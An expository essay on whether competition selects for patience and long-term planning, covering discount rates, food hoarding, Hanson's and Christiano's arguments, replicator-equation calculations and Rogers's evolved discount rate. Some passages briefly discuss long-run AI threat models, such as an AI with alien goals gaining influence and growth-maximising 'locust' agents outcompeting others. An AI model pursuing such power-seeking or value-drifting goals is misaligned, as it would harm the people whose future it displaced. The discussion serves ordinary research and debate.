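# Does Competition Select for Longer Time Horizons? The Argument and the Evidence of Short-Termism in Animals, Institutions and Trained AI

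## What a time horizon is and how selection could change it

A time horizon is the stretch of the future that bears on what an agent does now. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Biologists study time horizons through the timing of growth and reproduction, economists through saving and investment, and computer scientists through programs that learn from rewards. Genes, customs, firms and fortunes that provide well for the future should outlast those that provide badly, so one might expect competition to lengthen time horizons. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Coming* that it eventually will, though he grants that almost all the behaviour competition has produced so far concerns the short term. Judging the argument requires knowing what might lengthen, because "looking ahead" can mean several different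 things.

### Preparing for winter with and without a plan

A young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has lived through a winter. In *Instinct vs. Insight*, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley take this as a sign that instinct drives the hoarding. A farmer who saves part of the harvest as seed for spring does something that looks similar, but the farmer knows what the grain is for and may go a little hungry in winter to save it.

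The farmer's restraint depends on patience and a planning horizon. Patience is about what an agent wants, and a patient farmer values next year's harvest more than a fuller stomach now. A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent represents consequences and lets them change what it does now. A farmer could have either without the other. One who foresees the empty field but doesn't care about next year will eat the seed, and so will one who cares a great deal but doesn't know that saved grain could grow into a crop.

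The squirrel needs neither. Its hoarding is an evolved reaction to a present cue, which selection shaped because it pays off later, and the squirrel has no plan. Even bacteria prepare in this sense. *E. coli* passes through a part of the gut rich in the sugar lactose before it reaches a part rich in maltose, and it switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours early. As Suddendorf and colleagues explain, strains that did this at the right moment multiplied faster than strains that did it too soon, too late or never. Selection needed only genetic differences and a reliable order of events to produce this behavior.

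Evolved reactions can be subtle. In the field study *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, squirrels stored 99% of the hazelnuts they received in autumn and 76% of those they received in summer, but ate most of their peanuts in both seasons. They sensibly adjusted their storing to the food and the time of year, and a rule tied to present cues could produce all of this behavior.

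A plan differs from a reaction in that it changes when the expected later consequence changes, even if the present cue stays the same. A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with the underside of her bill, and if an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, she finishes the movement anyway. A similar test works for a farmer who saves grain for seed. If a trader credibly promises cheap seed in the spring, a farmer who saves by plan will eat or sell some of the grain, while one who saves because the village always has will go on saving. Seed-saving may therefore be partly a reaction, driven by custom rather than instinct.

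The test is hard to run on animals. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, ask for voluntary behaviour that solves a problem the animal does not yet have. They want experimenters to rule out chance, innate tendencies, learned responses to cues and general knowledge before calling the behaviour foresight about a particular event. The best-known attempts use jays, which store food. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a design in which scrub jays learned what each of two compartments offered for breakfast by waking up in it. In the evening they ate in a central compartment and could store leftovers in the other two. Scrub jays have stored more food where they had learned to expect none in the morning. Canada jays have not, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, and critics dispute whether even the successes show human-like foresight.

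### Discount rates and effective horizons

The standard measure of an agent's patience is its discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value to the agent for each unit of time it is delayed. A patient agent has a low discount rate. The discount factor expresses the same thing as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A discount rate of 1% per step corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward two steps away has a weight of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

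A discount factor implies a rough length. Take a reward of 1 at every step, starting now and going on forever. Its total discounted value is

S = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …

Everything after the first term is 0.99 times the whole sum, so S = 1 + 0.99S, which gives S = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent values the endless stream as much as 100 steps of undiscounted reward, and this number is the effective horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of a program that learns to control an engine, gives the usual rule of thumb that such an agent takes about 100 future steps into account. This is a little loose, because later rewards still count. A reward at step 100 has a weight of 0.37, and 37% of the stream's total value lies beyond that step.

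Converting a discount factor into a length of time also requires knowing how long each step lasts. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) calculates that a factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 trading days for an investor who adjusts a portfolio daily, and that 0.95 gives 20 weeks for one who adjusts it weekly. These horizons are the same, since a week has five trading days, even though 0.95 alone would suggest a much shorter one.

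An effective horizon describes how an agent weights later rewards, not whether it can foresee them. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 may still have a planning horizon of three steps.

### When to wait

Whether an agent should wait depends on both its discount rate and how fast the reward grows. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies one rule to decisions in biology, economics, psychology and machine learning. An agent should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. The value of a reward collected at time τ is its size, R(τ), multiplied by a discount weight, G(τ), which shrinks as τ increases. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the percentage growth rates of its factors, so value rises as long as R grows faster than G shrinks, and peaks when the two rates are equal.

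Their simplest example with a definite answer is a reward that grows linearly, such as a resource that accumulates one unit per unit of time. At time τ its size is τ and its growth rate is 1/τ, which is 20% at time 5 and 10% at time 10. If the discount rate is a constant 0.05, the discount weight is e^(−0.05τ). The growth rate equals the discount rate when 1/τ = 0.05, which is at time 20.

| Time of collection | Size of reward | Growth rate at that time | Value seen from time 0 |
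|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 7.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.5% | 5.4 |

With a discount rate of 0.025, the best time to collect would be 40 and the reward would be twice as large. If the reward instead grew at a constant percentage rate, an agent would collect it at once when that rate was below its discount rate and wait forever when it was above.

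Tannira and Bettencourt also give this agent the kind of choice psychologists use to measure patience, between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. When the agent can collect at time 15 or time 20, it waits, because the reward grows by a third and its discount rate requires growth of only 28% over five units of time. When it can collect at time 20 or time 25, it takes the earlier reward, because waiting would now increase the reward by only a quarter. The discount rate is the same in both cases, but an experimenter who looked only at the choices could easily conclude that the agent had become less patient. In general, a slowdown in the growth of a reward has the same effect on behaviour as a higher discount rate, so estimating someone's patience accurately requires an accurate estimate of what they expected to gain by waiting.

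### Where discounting comes from

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three broad origins. One is intrinsic impatience, a preference for sooner over later that economists and psychologists often assume but seldom explain.

They consider the most important source of discounting to be the risk that the agent never collects the reward. The agent may die first, or the reward may rot or be destroyed. The discount factor is then the chance that a reward available at one step will still be available at the next. A factor of 0.99 means a 1% risk of loss per step, so a reward lasts 100 steps on average, which equals the effective horizon.

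Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, surveyed measurements of the hazard of theft for animals that hoard food and found that other animals often steal between 2% and 30% of hidden food per day. Treated as discount rates, these losses give effective horizons of 50 days and just over three days. At 2% a day, about 9% of a store survives four months, so storing is worthwhile only if a nut in midwinter is worth at least about eleven in autumn. That is plausible for an animal close to starving. At 30% a day, almost nothing survives four months, and no winter is harsh enough to make storing worthwhile. Vander Wall and Jenkins therefore doubt that some long-term hoarders recover much of the food they hide themselves, and they propose that hoarding persists because hoarders also raid one another's stores.

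The remaining origin of discounting is a change in the standard that gives a reward its value. Inflation is a familiar example, since a fixed sum of money buys less each year. In evolution, the standard is population size, because what matters is the share of later generations that descends from an individual. If a population grows by 2% a year, a birth one year later contributes a share about 2% smaller. Rates from different origins add together, so a 1% yearly risk of death and 2% population growth produce a discount rate of about 3%.

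Whether a short horizon is a fault depends on which of these origins it has. Short-termism here means acting on near consequences when weighing later ones would better serve the agent's goals or survival. An animal that eats its food at once because thieves would take it by morning discounts steeply, but it is not short-termist, since a more patient animal in the same wood would do worse. Even if selection removes short-termism, it may leave much discounting in place wherever life is dangerous or populations grow fast.

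Behaviour can look like discounting without involving impatience, hazard or a changing standard. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) model agents who are perfectly patient but bad at forecasting. Such an agent makes a noisy estimate of a future event's value and, knowing the estimate is noisy, adjusts it towards the usual value of events of that kind. The more distant the event, the noisier the estimate and the larger the adjustment, so the agent responds less to the event's true value. In their numerical example, the usual value is 1 and the event's true value is 3. Agents value the event at 3 if it is in the present, but on average they expect 2 if it is ten periods away and 1.2 if it is ninety periods away. This decline follows a hyperbolic curve, which psychologists often fit to the choices of people and animals.

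So we can't tell from choices alone whether an agent lacks patience or foresight, but giving it better information can sometimes distinguish the two. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an agent appears to discount less as its information improves, and not at all once its information is complete. An agent that truly cares less about later rewards would still choose the sooner one.

### What selection needs and what it can act on

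In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gives three general conditions for selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these differences. Inheritance need not be genetic, so a custom of saving seed that children learn from their parents can spread by selection just as a gene can. Anything that varies, leaves copies, and spreads or dies out is a unit of selection, and that can include a firm or a fortune. Selection under these conditions also does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin noted that biologists at the time had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual but almost no direct verification.

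Selection works faster when the difference in success is larger. In one of Lewontin's examples, pollen with one form of a gene beats pollen with another by 2.7 to 1, and the losing form becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. With an advantage of 1% per generation, the same change takes about 231 generations, or some six thousand years for human genes. Timing also matters, because selection acts on success as it accrues. Suppose a custom reduces its holders' growth by 1% each generation but would benefit them enormously after 500 generations. By then, its holders would have become about 150 times rarer relative to their rivals, and in a small population they would probably have died out before the benefit arrived.

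When all three conditions hold, selection can produce future-directed behaviour in two ways. It can fix the behaviour itself, as in the squirrel, or it can shape what the individual wants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain when each is likely. Where a problem stays the same for many generations, selection can fix the response directly. Where local conditions are too new for that, the individual has information it could not have inherited, such as which hillside has berries this year, and it does better with a set of wants and the freedom to pursue them. Robson and Robalino compare this to a firm's owner setting the manager's incentives and leaving daily decisions to the manager.

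They also show why an inherited preference can beat learning from scratch. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each once and commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, picks A two-thirds of the time. It then averages 1.56 offspring from the option it settles on, while an individual born preferring A always picks it and averages 1.67. At those rates, the ratio of individuals born preferring A to those that experiment would double in about ten generations. A preference for waiting could spread in the same way if waiting had led to more offspring for many generations of ancestors.

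Selection can also act on the ability to plan, but planning takes brain tissue, and brain tissue takes food. In its introduction, *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* gives this food requirement as a reason why planning may fail to evolve even where it would help. It adds that innate rules keyed to present cues often come close to the best possible schedule, even for a long migration. Patience and planning are also of little use without each other, because to plan for next winter an animal must both care about it and be able to connect it with what it does today. An evolved reaction requires neither patience nor planning, so selection can stretch the gap between an act and its payoff to half a year while the animal's own planning horizon stays at a few minutes.

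## The argument that competition favours longer views

Hanson uses "long view" to mean caring about the distant future and planning effectively for it. A squirrel that buries enough food for half a year does not take a long view in this sense. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that competition will produce agents that take a long view, and that these agents will come to dominate. He thinks this may matter as much as the founding of a world government or the discovery of alien life.

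### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts from the claim that history is a fierce competition among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. "Control" here only means still being around later. Such a competition can run for billions of years without rewarding anyone for thinking ahead, so it is not very surprising that the resulting behaviour is mostly short-term.

Hanson sees the same short-term focus in machine learning systems and concludes that planning over long periods is much harder. Planning horizons have still grown. Predators and prey evolved brains that plan over part of a chase or fight, and human foragers did not plan much further ahead. In his account, it then took a lot of cultural selection to produce farmers who plan a year ahead and save grain for winter meals and spring sowing. Organisations today can reliably carry out modest plans lasting a few years but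 fail badly at much larger or longer ones.

Hanson's argument is a sketch without measurements, and its clearest example, farming, supports a narrower claim than the one Hanson draws. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that farming spread because it fed more people from the same area of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. Competition lengthened horizons in this case because the more productive way of living happened to require planning for the year, and it may not do so where longer plans bring no such gain.

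The last step is the prediction that units with a long view will gain a large enough advantage to dominate if competition goes on for long enough. Hanson gives no date, and competition might not last that long. Assadi names three developments that might end it: a world government that bans advantageous practices, close coordination among states, and defences so strong that a community can ignore its rivals. A commenter on another of Hanson's posts, *Long Views Are Competitive*, argues that competition between states has already weakened. Since 1945 the great powers have largely suppressed wars of conquest, so badly run countries that a neighbour would once have conquered now survive.

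Hanson calls the move towards long views a "race to the top", because every nation, religion, city, firm and family would gain by learning to plan effectively for the long term. Nobody has to wait for a global agreement, and someone who wants to help the world can do so by helping any one of these groups plan better. In an arms race, by contrast, each side's best move leaves both worse off.

The comparison holds as long as the benefits of a long view go to whoever takes it. A city that maintains its water supply for the next century keeps most of the benefit, but a country that pays to deflect an asteroid shares the benefit with every rival, so even a country with a very long view might prefer that somebody else pay. Hanson mainly hopes that groups with long views would stop tolerating avoidable risks to humanity's survival, but reducing many of those risks would also benefit a group's rivals.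 He concedes that coordination failures could still lead to bad outcomes.

Hanson also warns against promoting long views by adopting whatever long-term plans advocates now recommend, because the poor quality of such plans is one of the main obstacles. Part of the trouble is that the author of a fifty-year plan can have a long, comfortable career before anyone discovers a mistake, whereas a five-year plan that goes wrong can wreck its author's career. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, though he admits that few long-term ones have been tried.

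### Why long views do not dominate yet

If competition has been about the future for billions of years, the present neglect of the future needs explaining. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson first asks whether the neglect is real. Governments fail to adopt many policies that advocates defend on long-term grounds, such as measures against global warming. But other people dispute the value of those policies, and a government that cares about the future may still fail to coordinate with others.

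Hanson finds stronger evidence in financial returns, which have long been well above economic growth rates. If investments return 5% a year while the economy grows by 3%, an organisation that reinvests everything will increase its share of the world's wealth nearly sevenfold in a century. Individuals have an excuse for not trying this, because they die and cannot control the people who later spend their money. Nations and religions have less of an excuse, and Hanson asks why they do not save more and buy future influence cheaply. He also cites the poor record of very large, slow projects and the tendency of families to lose a fortune within three generations.

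Religions and ideologies are the one fairly clear exception. They give up resources now to gain influence later when they indoctrinate the young, preach to possible converts and make it hard for members to leave. Hanson thinks farming-era societies arguably did the same by promoting large families and war.

He offers three explanations for this pattern:

- **Genes still rule.** Culture changes faster than genes do, but genes still set how steeply people discount the future, at roughly a factor of two per generation in a sexually reproducing species.
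- **Bad human reasoning.** People are good at improving behaviour by trial and error and terrible at constructing long-term plans in the abstract. Groups learned long ago not to trust such plans, or to pile up resources that somebody could steal. They put their effort into converts, children, prestige and war, which are harder to steal or mismanage.
- **Cultures learn slowly.** Cultures have not yet found a good general method for making and carrying out long-term plans. They have found methods that work in a few areas, and elsewhere they have mostly failed to escape the influence of genes.

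Hanson leans towards the explanation that cultures learn slowly, which he describes as a compromise. Missionary religion is a problem for the claim that genes alone are in charge, since a celibate missionary who converts strangers spreads his faith but not his genes. Missionary religion does not help to decide between bad reasoning and slow learning, however. Conversion is hard to embezzle, as the bad reasoning explanation would predict, but it is also a specialised method that some cultures happened to discover, which fits slow learning.

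Better forecasting would help end the neglect if bad reasoning causes it, but if genes set the discount rate, people with excellent forecasts would still prefer to spend the money now.

### Christiano's case that selection favours patience

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2013 while asking whether competition would eventually eliminate altruism. In *Why might the future be good?*, he argues that evolution does not inherently favour selfishness. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people would be foolish to spend everything on happiness now while another agent, which wants to fill the universe with copies of itself, expanded unchecked. Both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, and they can wait until much later to act on their different goals.

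Selection then has little effect on what the two agents ultimately want, but it does affect how much they care about later outcomes, because an agent that spends its resources today has less influence tomorrow. "What natural selection selects for is patience," Christiano writes, and he expects the people with the most influence in a thousand years to be those who cared today about what happens then. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who want to shape the future may have more children to do so.

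His political example is weaker. He suggests that people who care how government looks in a century will use their influence to shape that future instead of to win today. But a rival who wins today may be able to undo their work, so in politics patience is an advantage only where early work is hard to reverse.

Christiano acknowledges that history does not look much like this, and he gives two reasons. The first is that animals, including humans, do not choose their actions by reasoning back from a distant goal. Their goals are mostly local, and their large-scale behaviour emerges from many drives and rules of thumb. A wish for descendants would not have been enough to guide them, so they evolved drives that lead to descendants even when pursued short-sightedly. He notices something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while those with other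 aims find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising those aims.

The second reason is that values are hard to pass on. Parents cannot choose children who share their values, and each generation starts with a fresh set. Foundations have the same problem because they can expand only by hiring, and their staff gradually pull them back towards the values of the population they come from. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and concern for the year 3000 has never passed on reliably. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could change this by letting each generation directly control the next one's values. Assadi describes how that might work: software can be copied exactly, error correction can protect complex information, and operators could return a system to an earlier state if it had drifted.

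These two reasons mean that the historical record does not count against the argument, but also that it gives the argument little support. On Christiano's own account, selection for patience requires agents that plan well and pass on their values accurately, and no such population has existed. Where planning is poor, selection favours agents that directly want food, territory or growth, and indifference to the distant future does them little harm.

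### How fast a small advantage spreads

"Eventually" can mean very different lengths of time. Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano's essay, uses a standard formula called the replicator equation to follow groups with different outlooks:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is its growth rate and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. The share rises as long as the group grows faster than average. If there are only two groups and one always grows faster by a fixed amount, however small, its share approaches 100%.

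Working in discrete steps shows how long this takes. Suppose people with a long view make up 1% of a population, so that there is 1 of them for every 99 others, and suppose their numbers grow by a factor 10% larger than everyone else's at each step. After n steps the ratio of long-viewers to others is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

They reach 5% of the population when the ratio is 5 to 95, which requires 1.1ⁿ to equal 5.21, so n is ln 5.21 / ln 1.1, or about 17 steps. They reach half when the ratio is 1, which requires 1.1ⁿ to equal 99 and takes about 48 steps.

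| Growth advantage per step | Steps from 1% to 5% | Steps from 1% to 50% | Steps from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 48 | 71 |
| 1% | 166 | 462 | 683 |
| 0.1% | 1,650 | 4,600 | 6,800 |

If each step is a human generation of 25 years, a 10% advantage takes the group with longer views from 1% of the population to half in about 1,200 years. A 1% advantage takes about 11,500 years, roughly as long as farming has existed. More than a third of that time passes before the group reaches 5%, so long views could remain rare through thousands of years of steady selection for them.

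The calculation assumes that the advantage applies at every step. Looking ahead tends to help more at some times than at others, since a full granary is most useful in a famine. If the 10% advantage appears in only one step out of four and the groups grow equally in the other three, the time to reach half quadruples to about 193 steps.

A long view may also slow a group's growth in ordinary times, because stored grain feeds nobody. Suppose it lowers relative growth by 3% in each of the three ordinary steps. Over the whole four-step cycle, the group's numbers relative to the others change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.97³, or 1.004, and reaching half now takes more than 4,600 steps. If the reduction is 3.2%, the factor is 0.998 and the group slowly disappears. This happens even though a gain of 10% and three losses of 3.2% add up to a small gain, because growth compounds.

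Changing technology can also interrupt an advantage. Assadi argues that recent technological change has been too fast for selection to finish, because practices that succeed at one level of technology may fail at the next. If a practice gives its holders a 10% advantage for 17 steps and then becomes useless, their share will grow from 1% to 5% and stop there. A supporter of Hanson could answer that planning is a general ability, so good planners would drop the old practice and find a new one. That is true, but fast change also makes the distant future harder to forecast, which reduces what planners gain by looking far ahead.

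Poor copying limits the spread of longer views more than delay does. Suppose long-viewers again have a steady advantage of 10%, but at each step 5% of them lapse into the ordinary view and nobody moves the other way. At first they still grow relative to the others, by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per step. But as they become more common, they raise the population's average growth, so their advantage over that average shrinks while the lapse rate stays the same. If their share is p, average growth is 1 + 0.1p times that of the short-viewers. The share stops rising when 1 + 0.1p equals 1.045, at p = 0.45, so long-viewers never become a majority, however long competition lasts.

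If more than about 9% lapse at each step, the group dies out despite its advantage. With an advantage of only 1%, a 1% lapse rate is enough to prevent growth. A weak advantage would therefore spread a long view only if families, religions and foundations passed that view on almost perfectly. This makes bad copying a more serious obstacle than Christiano's brief treatment suggests.

### Whether long-range planners would survive

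In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about the long-term future, raised a related doubt. He pointed out that Christiano's forecast relied on several unstated assumptions. People would have to build planners with stable values before evolution went much further, and give them the altruistic values people have now. The planners would then have to outcompete rivals with short horizons and drifting values, or at least survive alongside them.

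Christiano agreed that values might change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this above 50% but below 90%. He found the doubt about survival less convincing, because a competitor that cannot reason about the future seemed to him weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

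Dai then objected more specifically that the kind of value-stable planner people could build in time may be too inefficient to survive competition from other designs, even if it could survive without competitors. Christiano's answer concerns the long run, and Dai's objection is that planners may not get that far. Like the custom whose benefit arrives only after 500 generations, they could be at a small disadvantage at every step and die out before the benefit arrived.

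Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* that keeping values stable takes resources, which an agent that does not mind what its successors value can use for growth instead. Agents that reflect less and take fewer precautions may also gain an advantage, he adds, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Both effects are possibilities rather than measured results, but they show how a short-sighted competitor could win through ordinary growth, without the single decisive blow that Christiano had in mind.

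### Whether dominance by long views would be good

Hanson calls the prospect of a future that nobody neglects "wonderfully good". He argues that people today put a vast future at risk because they scarcely consider it, and that this would end once the dominant groups took a long view. He accepts that there may still be fights over which direction the future should take. Whether the outcome is good therefore depends on what the winners want, and the argument from competition implies only that they want something distant and can pursue it.

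Christiano tries to fill this gap by asking what people's long-term preferences are like now. He thinks people who consider the far future tend to reach socially praiseworthy judgments. They mostly want their better-informed preferences to prevail over hasty ones, and they are sensitive to fairness. Even someone who cares especially about one nation wants people to flourish, and Christiano regards that partiality as a modest distortion of caring about everyone. He guesses that a bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be worse than his own ideal by perhaps a factor of 10, but probably not 1,000. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

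Crawford objects that fanatics also take long views. Religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists have all had a vision of how the world should be for generations to come. In one of his examples, careful long-termists, who care strongly about the future and roughly share Christiano's values, start at 1% of the population, fanatics start at 0.2%, and short-termists make up the rest. Under the replicator equation, with growth rates of 1.5 for the careful group, 1.8 for the fanatics and 1 for the short-termists, the careful group's share rises to just over 20% and then declines permanently.

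The careful group's share starts to decline because fanatics raise the population's average growth. The share rises only while that average is below the group's own growth of 1.5. The share peaks at about 20%, when fanatics make up 50% of the population and short-termists 30%, which brings the average to 1.5. After that, the careful group still grows faster than the short-termists but loses share to the fanatics. Selection favours longer views throughout, and the population ends up consisting of fanatics.

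Crawford does not predict this outcome, and he finds it implausible that any one fanatical group would keep the higher rate permanently. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the rest fall to 0.8. A careful group with a steady rate of 1.5 overtakes them all, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster. Fanaticism has tended to spread in times of fear and upheaval, so the outcome would depend heavily on how often such times recur. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities here, so confidence in a good future is unjustified.

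Crawford also doubts that careful long-termists would gain influence over short-termists. Long-termists may hesitate where others act, because they know that drastic actions can have terrible consequences and are unsure which values they would hold after more thought. Short-termists can also have lasting effects without caring about them. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

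Waiting need not put a cautious agent at a disadvantage. If it keeps its share of resources, it can act later with better information, and it loses out only if somebody else makes an irreversible move in the meantime. The climate agreement example shows that a person can affect the distant future without steering it towards anything they want. This does little to help short-termists dominate, but it weakens the case that dominance by long-viewers would lead to a good outcome, because they could hold most of the power and still inherit damage that nobody intended.

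Dai and Christiano returned to the subject in 2019, in the discussion of Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that a group of people could influence the long-run future in any way that a similarly sized AI with goals unlike ours could. Christiano suggested that people's heavy spending on the near term might give such an AI only a one-time advantage. Dai called this "too glib", arguing that if people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss of influence could destroy much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he also worries about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to damage it.

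Carlsmith goes further and argues that some values may have a lasting advantage. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most agents that reached a new galaxy would want to keep some of it for whatever they care about, but a locust would burn all of it to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. Unlike the locust, Christiano's two agents both wanted resources for some further purpose, which is why they could behave identically until a late stage. No one can bargain with a locust to slow down, because speed is what it wants.

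The example is speculative, and how persuasive it is depends on the physics of space travel and on whether defenders could hold what they had. Carlsmith also allows that a world of locusts might contain consciousness, cooperation and variety, if these prove useful for growth. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition substantially, and this frightens him because the power to restrain competitors could itself become oppressive.

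Assadi uses farming to illustrate a future that competition produced and almost nobody would have chosen, since early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced. In Hanson's account, farming is also the step at which human planning stretched to a year. The people who took the longest view then available did win, but they were worse fed than their predecessors for a long time.

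Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that taking a long view forces attention to competition. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours must avoid falling off a cliff but doesn't need to work, eat or keep friends. Someone who cares about the next decade has to do all of these, in competition with other people. A nation dealing with a two-year pandemic can borrow heavily and neglect its schools, while one that hopes to prosper for a century has to compare its debt, savings, birth rate and institutions with those of its rivals. A firm with slightly high costs will probably last the year but is less likely to stay profitable for decades.

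Hanson complains that people who claim to take long views today mostly debate what they want and assume that somebody will bring competition under control. A commenter on the post defends them, arguing that if competition is intense, the world will settle into much the same state whatever anyone does now, so people unsure how intense it will be should concentrate on the cases where it is mild and their choices matter. This defence works only if intense competition erases the effects of early choices, and Hanson's advice to join a group and help it win assumes that it does not.

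If Hanson is right about the constraint, it also limits how much good a long view can do, because a group that looks further ahead must spend more on keeping up with rivals and less on the things it wanted a future for. He accepts that ordinary people may never be able to take long views, and he considers handing long-term choices to computer emulations of human brains, which would naturally have longer views if they ran slowly, or to organisations that people release from tight human control and leave to selection. Hanson says it gives him pause that these entities might want things that the people alive at the time do not. But he fears that if ordinary humans discount the future, letting their preferences decide would mean neglecting it forever.

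## The discount rate that natural selection gives to genes

Genetic selection has operated for far longer than competition among religions or firms, so if competition reliably favoured patience, the effect should show first in the inherited preferences of animals and people. Economists and anthropologists have modelled the discount rate that genetic selection would produce. They disagree about the figure, but their models predict a definite rate, which depends on births, deaths, population growth and inheritance. A gene that made its bearers either more or less patient than this would become less common.

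### Saving for the next generation

In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) asked how much each generation would save for its descendants if natural selection had shaped its preferences. People in their model live for one period and invest in their children, and the population grows until the environment can support no more. Selection favors people who follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption.

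A family can break this rule by saving too little, which leaves its descendants few tools and small stores, or by saving too much. If it saves too much, the last additions to its stock yield less than it takes to maintain them and to provide the same for each additional child. More saving helps only until its return falls to the population's growth rate, because the stock has to grow that fast to keep the same amount per person.

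Natural selection therefore favors a discount rate between generations equal to the rate of population growth. Hansson and Stuart's agents behave as if they gave equal weight to the average well-being of every generation. In a population of constant size, a benefit to descendants a thousand years from now would count as much as the same benefit today.

In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate the discount rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. He notes that the upper end assumes preferences can evolve fast enough to follow a few centuries of growth. He adds that Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, so either selection has not produced these preferences or the model is missing something.

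### Rogers's factor of two

Hansson and Stuart leave out sexual reproduction by treating a child as a genetic copy of its parent, whereas a human child inherits only half of each parent's genes. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out what difference this makes.

He assumes that preferences have reached an equilibrium in which no mutation affecting patience could spread. Three rates of exchange between present and future must then be equal. The first is the rate at which a person can trade a present benefit for a later one without changing their fitness, meaning their long-run genetic contribution. The second is the rate at which the person is willing to make that trade. If these two differed, people would accept some trades that reduced their fitness, and a mutation that made them refuse those trades would spread. The third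 is the market rate, and people lend or borrow until their own rate matches it.

Rogers uses reproductive value to find the fitness rate. Reproductive value is an individual's expected future contribution to the gene pool, with later births discounted by population growth. A woman's reproductive value is high at 20, when most of her births are ahead of her, and close to zero by 45. The idea comes from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who described the population growth rate as the interest rate at which a newborn's expected births are worth exactly one birth. Collins's *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* quotes Fisher's further remark that populations do not seem to grow nearly as fast as money earns interest.

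Now suppose a gene leads a mother to accept a slightly lower chance of survival in order to raise her daughter's chance of survival T years later. The gene neither spreads nor declines if

cost × V(mother) = benefit × V(daughter) × r × e^(−gT)

Here V is reproductive value, g is the population's growth rate, and e^(−gT) is the discount for that growth. Relatedness, r, is one half, the chance that the daughter carries a rare gene her mother has.

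Rogers considers a benefit that reaches the daughter when she is as old as her mother was when she paid for it. The two reproductive values are then equal and cancel, which leaves

benefit / cost = e^(gT) / r = 2e^(gT)

In a constant population, the benefit must be twice the cost. Money invested at an interest rate i grows by a factor of e^(iT) over the same period, so equilibrium requires e^(iT) = 2e^(gT). Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives

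i = ln(2)/T + g

Here T is the length of a generation. Rogers sets T at 28.9 years, the average age of mothers at the birth of their daughters in Taiwan in 1906, and assumes that the human population barely grew for most of its history. The predicted discount rate is 0.693/28.9, or 2.4% a year, which he considers reasonably close to long-term interest rates after inflation.

| Generation length | No population growth | 1% growth a year | 2% growth a year |
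|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 25 years | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 28.9 years | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 35 years | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Rogers argues that only the long-run average of the population growth rate, g, matters, because genetic preferences change too slowly to adjust to a baby boom. For humans this average must have been close to zero, since even 1% growth a year would multiply a population by about 22,000 in a thousand years.

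This is the factor of two per generation that Hanson attributes to genes. At that rate, a benefit to descendants ten generations away, or 289 years at Rogers's generation length, counts for about a thousandth as much as the same benefit now.

### What changes when parents copy themselves whole

With relatedness left as r, Rogers's formula is

i = −ln(r)/T + g

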